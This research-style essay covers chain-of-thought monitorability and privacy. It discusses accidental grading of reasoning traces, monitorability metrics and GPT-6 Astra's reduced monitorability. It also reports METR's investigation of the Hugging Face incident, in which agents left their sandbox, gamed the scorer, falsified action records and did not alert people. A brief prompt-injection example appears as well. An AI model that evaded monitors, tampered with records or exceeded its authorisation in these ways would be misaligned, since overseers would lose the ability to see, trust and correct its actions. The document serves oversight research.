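A developer could hide the reasoning trace from the grader and reward only the answer. For example, the output filter that checks messages before release could also score answers in training and lower the reward for any that contain private data. *Beyond Correctness* similarly penalised answers that exposed the model's reasoning.

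The trace can change even though the filter never reads it. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a model may reach high-scoring answers more easily if it avoids reasoning that can lead to low-scoring ones.

Suppose Jane's assistant mentions her asthma in half of its reasoning traces when it books a restaurant. It tells the restaurant about the asthma in 30% of the runs with those traces and 5% of the other runs. The filter penalises only these leaks. Of the unpenalised runs, 42% (0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475)) have a trace that mentions asthma, compared with 50% of all runs, so training on this reward will make such traces rarer.

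A habit can also spread from the answer to the reasoning trace because the same weights produce both. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this *spillover* and says researchers have observed it. A November 2025 paper states the finding in its title, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

Some of these changes are harmless. If the assistant stops using Jane's asthma when it books restaurants, a trace that doesn't mention asthma is accurate. The change is harmful if the trace omits the asthma but it still affects what the assistant does. The filter can't distinguish these cases. A filter that matches only exact words also misses paraphrases, so the model can earn the full reward even if it tells the restaurant about "a breathing condition".

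Using separate adapters for the trace and the answer might help, because the penalty could then change only the adapter that writes the answer and leave the weights that write the trace unchanged. But training this way also couldn't teach the model to reason better about privacy. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* used two such adapters but trained both by imitation, so it didn't test this idea.

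The simplest precaution is to use the filter only on finished messages, where it puts no pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. But developers can unintentionally reintroduce that pressure if they later train the model on conversations that passed the filter.

### Traces that OpenAI graded by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning traces of some of its models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found the mistake by building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that could see traces scored 1.5% of *trajectories*, or complete attempts at a task.

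OpenAI then looked for damage. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, its evidence came from several tests:

- Graders that could see the trace disagreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access disagreed when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' scores for *monitorability*, a measure of how much an overseer can learn from the trace, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
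- OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change several properties of traces. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its objections were about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect.

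The comparison of graders could easily miss a small effect. If two graders without access to the trace disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of scores. OpenAI treats the scale of the whole training run as commercially sensitive, but Redwood Research guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, up to 1.5 billion tokens (1% of 1.5% of the total) could have put pressure on the trace. That may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability has used.

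Rare admissions are even harder to check. Redwood Research imagines a model whose trace mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 per million trajectories overall, and a grader that penalizes only those. (The review's overall figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning its goals without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

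Detecting the change would require a large sample of traces. If 0.1% of traces contain an admission, someone who reads 1,000 still has a 37% chance of seeing none, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the training had made the models suppress mentions of misaligned goals or other worrying things. Even then, it expected the reasoning trace to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence that the model had bad goals.

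In response to the review, OpenAI expanded its post to answer Redwood Research's most important questions. Redwood Research still thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting its evidence selectively.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed far fewer traces in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

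A developer who trains a model for privacy could easily repeat the error by passing the whole output, including the reasoning trace, to a leak detector. But keeping traces away from graders may not be enough. Redwood Research thinks spillover could matter more than the small share of traces that OpenAI graded. Fine-tuning on text from older models could also matter more, because it can pass those models' habits on to the new one.

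### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace, the model's actions, or both. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments. The table shows what each kind might look like for Jane's assistant.

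| Kind of test | How it works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change something in the context and test whether the monitor can tell that it affected the model's behaviour | Add asthma to Jane's profile, then ask whether it made the assistant call her appointment urgent |
| Process | Experts list the valid ways to do a task, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used | Ask which rule the assistant used to choose what to tell the clinic |
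| Outcome property | Researchers measure a property of the output, and the monitor has to predict it | Ask whether the message to the restaurant contains data it shouldn't receive |

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it depends on both the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The name refers to the square of their geometric mean, which is their product:

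- g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 cases in which Jane's asthma affected the decision, and clears 90 of 100 in which it didn't, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

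Intervention tests need an extra step, because the model might have behaved the same way without the change. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, run each case 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, then calculate the total effect:

- Total effect = p₁ − p₀

p₁ is how often the behaviour occurs with the change, and p₀ is how often it occurs without. If the assistant calls the appointment urgent in 21 of 30 runs with asthma in the profile and in 6 of 30 without it, the total effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Dividing this by p₁ gives 0.71, so the asthma accounts for about 71% of the urgent requests. The metric for intervention tests uses this ratio.

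With only 30 runs, an effect can appear by chance. OpenAI originally kept every case with a positive effect, which let in many flukes. The newer method uses 60% of the runs to select cases whose effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, then calculates the score from the other 40%.

This correction explained why monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little left to detect. Privacy training could have the same effect. If a model really stops using private data, a monitor that looks for such use will have almost nothing to find, and an uncorrected score may fall.

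OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the reasoning trace than with only actions and answers in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two large training runs. A privacy measure that shortens the trace may therefore make a model harder to monitor even if the model isn't hiding anything.

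The tests are still unreliable in places. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking, and its score dropped sharply on a test that plants a memory in the context. In many of the cases behind that drop, the model openly used the memory in its trace and the monitor flagged it, but another model graded the answer as not biased by the memory. OpenAI thinks this mismatch explains much of the drop and plans to leave the test out of future reports until it has improved the grading.

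A reasoning trace can be monitorable without including every step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor can supply the missing step itself and still follow the reasoning.

A model can keep some details private without hiding its reasoning. If Jane's assistant writes that her health condition makes the appointment urgent, an overseer learns what kind of information affected the decision without learning that she has asthma. The overseer would lose that reason if the trace never mentioned her health. Training a model to use general terms or placeholders should therefore interfere less with oversight than training it to leave the information out, although the overseer will sometimes need the exact value, for example to check an age limit.

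Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model scores each trace for *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output). If a model used information about asthma but left it out of the trace, the trace should score badly on coverage. Emmons and colleagues intend the measure for ordinary behaviour and say it can't replace tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

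An overseer can also question a model after it finishes a task. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, with the original trace still in the context. Reading the reasoning behind the replies made monitoring more accurate, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time, while reading the replies alone helped less. The results are preliminary, but a developer concerned about privacy could use this method to keep routine traces sparse and ask for more only when investigating a problem.

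### Why disobedient reasoning is useful to overseers

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the model's reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models. The current frontier models among them followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of traces.

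An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The same models followed between 37.8% and 69.3% of comparable instructions about their final answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted in its trace that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times.

Telling a model to leave "asthma" out of its trace is the same kind of task as telling it to leave out "XOR", so it will probably fail for the same reason. This makes private information harder to protect, but it may help overseers, because a model that can't keep one word out of its trace on request may be equally unable to keep out a plan to deceive them.

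That second inference is less certain. OpenAI describes the tasks as a practical proxy, since they test whether models follow harmless instructions, not whether a model with bad goals could hide those goals. A model might also control some features of its trace better than those tested.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to make the conflict worse. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, control over the reasoning trace fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Longer reasoning also reduced this control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it by up to four percentage points.

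The training in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* works in the opposite direction. On a general instruction-following test, it raised the share of instructions that Qwen3 14B followed in its reasoning traces from 38.2% to 68.4%, and the share for Qwen3 8B from 39.3% to 76.3%. The tests differ, so these figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but both sets measure the same kind of ability. The researchers count the increase as a success, but OpenAI would treat it as a warning sign.

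Better control makes an instruction to keep something out of the trace more likely to work, whoever gives it, though it doesn't mean that the trained models hide misbehaviour. An attacker could plant instructions in a document telling Jane's assistant to send her medical history to a stranger and not to mention the request in its reasoning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The low scores from March 2026 no longer apply to OpenAI's newest models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

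OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. In some simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra succeeded while writing only tool calls and no reasoning.

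Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

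Counts of what a model writes have a similar weakness. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that its test for *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how others will grade or monitor it, measures only metagaming that appears in the trace. If a model learned to metagame silently, its score would improve.

Astra might be better than earlier models at following an instruction to keep private data out of its trace. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it is, because they cover instructions about things like wording and format. If Astra is better, the privacy gain would come from the same ability that makes it harder to oversee.

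It isn't clear why monitorability fell. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was committed to not putting direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of its frontier models. A month later, Guan and colleagues described the policy as an aim to avoid "strong" direct pressure. Under either version, rewarding a model's answers could still affect its reasoning traces indirectly.

The model's design could also hide some of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. The experts it cites worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

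The decline continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which would let it notice a decline before the model is finished.

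### An experiment that would settle the question for privacy

No published study appears to have measured monitorability before and after privacy training. Studies of privacy training count private words and check whether the model still does its task, while studies of monitorability don't train models for privacy. An experiment could combine the two by giving several copies of one open model the same amount of training.

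| Copy | Training | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary tasks with no privacy content | Whether further training alone changes the trace |
| Imitation | Cleaned traces | Whether copying examples teaches a general habit of omission |
| Instructions | Following instructions about the trace | Whether better control of the trace makes evasion easier |
| Answer penalty | Lower reward for private data in the answer | Whether the effect spreads to the trace |
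| Trace penalty | Lower reward for private data in the trace | Whether direct pressure does more damage |

The researchers would first use an intervention test to measure how often each copy uses a private fact, such as Jane's asthma. A monitor would then judge from each trace whether that fact had affected the answer. The researchers would also test the monitor on tasks unrelated to privacy, such as spotting a model that cheats on an impossible coding task.

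If a copy's answers depended on the asthma as often as before but the monitor could no longer detect this, the training would have hidden the data's influence as well as the data itself. If the monitor also got worse at detecting cheating, the training would have taught the model to hide more than private data. If the asthma no longer affected the answers, the trace would be accurate without mentioning it, and the researchers should report that there was no influence to detect, rather than a fall in monitorability.

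Researchers would have to compare traces of similar length, since shorter ones are harder to monitor anyway. Varying the amount of training would show how much it takes to make traces less informative. To address Redwood Research's objection, researchers could start with a model whose traces reveal a planted bad goal about one time in a thousand, then read enough traces after training to see whether these cases had disappeared while the average score stayed the same.

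## Deciding who may read the full reasoning

A provider that hides reasoning traces from users still has to decide who else may read them. Staff investigating a serious failure need more of the trace than a customer checking an answer does, so they may see more private data.

### Six kinds of reader

| Reader | What they need | What they receive now | Private data in a full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
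| End user | Grounds for trusting or rejecting the answer | A summary or nothing from the leading commercial services; the full trace from some open models | Their own data, plus any operator instructions or other people's records the model repeats |
| App developer | Enough to find faults and signs of tampering | At most a summary and an encrypted block; the full trace if they run an open model | Their users' data, most of which they already hold |
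| Provider's automated monitor | The trace, the tool calls and the order of events | At OpenAI, the available reasoning and tool actions from a growing range of internal work | Everything in the trace |
| Provider's human reviewer | The flagged passage and enough around it to recognise a false alarm | At OpenAI, alerts from the monitor | Data about strangers, including customers' users if the monitor covers customer traffic |
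| External evaluator | A fair sample of traces and a way to run tests | Whatever the provider agrees to share, sometimes only a draft report and answers to questions | None about real people if the tests use invented users |
| Incident investigator | All the traces from the period, unedited, with messages and tool records | In the Hugging Face case, about 1,300 full transcripts, read at OpenAI's offices | Anything the agents handled, including stolen credentials |

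Providers don't place the strictest limits on reading traces where the privacy risk is greatest. The developer of Jane's assistant already has her profile, so the trace would reveal little about her beyond what the model inferred. A reviewer at the provider who has never dealt with Jane could learn about her asthma from a flagged trace. Providers withhold traces from developers mainly for reasons other than privacy.

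### Whether users and developers should see traces

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written when o3 was a leading model, argues for wider access. People rely on models for legal work, medical advice and major decisions, but often can't check how a model reached its conclusion. Developers who used OpenAI's first reasoning model paid for every token of reasoning but didn't receive even a summary.

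The essay proposes full traces for businesses that use models in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision records that regulators can audit, rather than showing everything to everyone. It praised Anthropic for showing full reasoning, but Anthropic has since replaced this with summaries. DeepSeek went further than its American competitors by showing R1's traces to all users, and the feature was very popular.

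Developers also have a security reason to want access. Suppose a clinic's web page contains hidden text instructing Jane's assistant to send her medical history to another address. The developer can see the tool call that sends it, but may not know whether the model misunderstood the task or followed the hidden instructions. The full trace might show which happened, but a summary could leave that out.

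Encrypted blocks create a similar problem, because a developer can't read one that an attacker has planted. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green advises developers to check their apps' inputs for such blocks.

OpenAI hides traces because competitors could copy them and because showing them would create pressure to make them presentable. These are also the main arguments against wider access. A third is that traces can contain personal data, as *Leaky Thoughts* found.

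The first two arguments are much weaker against letting a few outside experts read the reasoning than against releasing it publicly. Copying a model requires many traces, and an evaluator who reads them at the provider's office can't take them away. A confidential reading also puts little commercial pressure on the provider to tidy up the traces. The privacy argument still applies, because an evaluator can read about Jane's asthma as easily as a customer can.

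A provider could meet part of the developer's security need without releasing the trace. Its own monitor could flag a document that seems to have redirected the model, though the developer would then have to trust the monitor.

### What the traces added in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour.

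Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

| Question | What the actions showed | What the reasoning added |
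|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack? | They took private data, which could look like simple theft of test answers | Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work |
| Did they recognise the attack as out of scope? | They went beyond the system assigned to them | Some wrote that the user had not authorised it, then continued |
| Did they consider telling a person? | None did | Between three and six considered it; reasons for not doing so included that it wasn't their task |
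| Whom were they trying to deceive? | They falsified some records | They mostly discussed fooling automated scoring and security checks, and very rarely people |

The agents discussed the scorer with each other, so their messages would have revealed some of this. But the messages couldn't show how often an agent had privately considered reporting the attack and decided against it.

The first row also affects the remedy. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that about 60% of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% to get solutions or other agents' work. If METR is right, protecting the answers better would leave much of the motive in place. But METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

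The reasoning also helped investigators interpret the record of actions, which was sometimes false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the record show false commands or results while developing a way to fool the scorer, and some wrote in their reasoning that a test had worked. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, so the two accounts conflict unless the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

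METR found no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning traces to fool the scorer. It isn't sure why, but suggests the reason may be that OpenAI tries not to train on traces. If so, the same policy that left private and embarrassing material in the traces also made them more useful to investigators.

OpenAI also reviewed traces of reasoning, actions and outputs from past training and tests. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. An investigator with only the July transcripts could not have seen these trends.

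### Who chose the records and who read them

For its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided a much fuller set, and METR discovered the successful falsification only after receiving that set. To test whether the new set was complete, METR looked for the agents behind 100 random messages and found the likely agent for 99.

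Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and that one of them failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

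OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A hundred short passages would be of little use in training a competing model, so OpenAI may have been more concerned about what they revealed about its methods. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model.

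METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But readers can't check METR's paraphrases against the originals, and METR left out one passage because it wasn't sure enough of the meaning to paraphrase it.

OpenAI's own account gives readers even less of the reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the technical report for quoting essentially none of it verbatim, though a timeline in OpenAI's accompanying post quotes at least one passage.

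METR still had unusually good access. By contrast, when Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of traces earlier in the year, it worked from a draft and discussions with staff. It noted that OpenAI might already have read enough traces to rule out a worrying possibility, but there wasn't enough public evidence to settle the matter.

METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's August work covered neither question, so it did not check OpenAI's account of what happened in training. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

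A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, calls for editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating accidents. The commenter suggests that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies won't agree to it.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting requirements of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

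### OpenAI's plan to monitor all work with tools

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored traces from its staff's use of coding agents, not from research such as the July tests. It has since added monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools.

The monitors check the available reasoning and the sequence of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

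OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises.

Küsters doubts that trace monitoring offers much practical protection, because detecting a problem in one run is easier than producing usable alerts across millions. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million runs, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to review.

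People also have to act on the alerts. On June 27, a security tool led OpenAI staff to agents that were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Under a new rule, staff need a good reason to let a run continue. That rule might have changed the team's advice, even if reading the traces would not have.

### When the provider has promised to keep nothing

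The July transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, so no promise to a customer required OpenAI to delete them. However, OpenAI has promised some customers zero data retention for their traffic.

An automated monitor can read a trace before the provider deletes it, but a person who receives the alert 30 minutes later may be unable to tell whether it is false because the trace is gone. The monitor also can't compare the request with earlier ones unless the provider keeps some record of them. That would be a serious weakness in a case like Hugging Face, where investigators had to follow messages between hundreds of agents.

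Where EU data protection law applies, the provider must also justify the personal data it uses and keeps. The data-minimisation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A reviewer looking for sabotage, for example, will rarely need Jane's name. The same article limits how long an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people. These rules don't ban monitoring, but they make it hard to justify keeping every trace in full in case it becomes useful.

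The table applies four possible arrangements to the Hugging Face case.

| Arrangement | What later readers could see | Probable result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check, then immediate deletion | The alert and the type of problem | OpenAI might have had an early warning, but METR would have had no traces |
| Deletion after seven days | Full traces for a week | By July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it would have deleted most of the evidence |
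| Masked copies for routine review | Traces with placeholders for private data | Most statements of motive would have survived |
| Logged access to originals | Full traces, for approved readers | Investigators could have checked everything, but would also have seen any private data |

Even a 30-day deletion period might have been too short. OpenAI would have deleted the last text from the attack, written on July 13, by August 12, three days before METR returned to read the fuller set. Any fixed deletion period therefore needs an exception that lets the provider keep relevant traces once an investigation begins.

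Masked copies would be most useful if each item had the same placeholder in every trace. If one agent found a password and another used it, a reviewer could follow PASSWORD_1 from one trace to the other without learning the password. But automatic masking misses some private data and can remove details a reviewer needs. Under EU law, masked data remains personal data if someone can link it back to a person.

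The provider would therefore have to keep the original traces separately for as long as it could justify keeping them. A reviewer who needed one would give a reason and get approval from someone outside the review team. The system would log who opened which trace, when and why, but would not copy the trace's text into the log.

OpenAI already offers zero retention to eligible customers, monitors much of its own frontier work, and has let METR read originals at its offices. Masked copies for routine review and logged access to originals are proposals, and the monitoring plan OpenAI published in August doesn't include them.

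If a customer has zero retention, the provider keeps no copy of the encrypted block, but after an incident the two could agree to decrypt the customer's copy for an investigator. This would work only if the customer had saved the block and the provider still had the key. It would be safer if each customer had a separate key.
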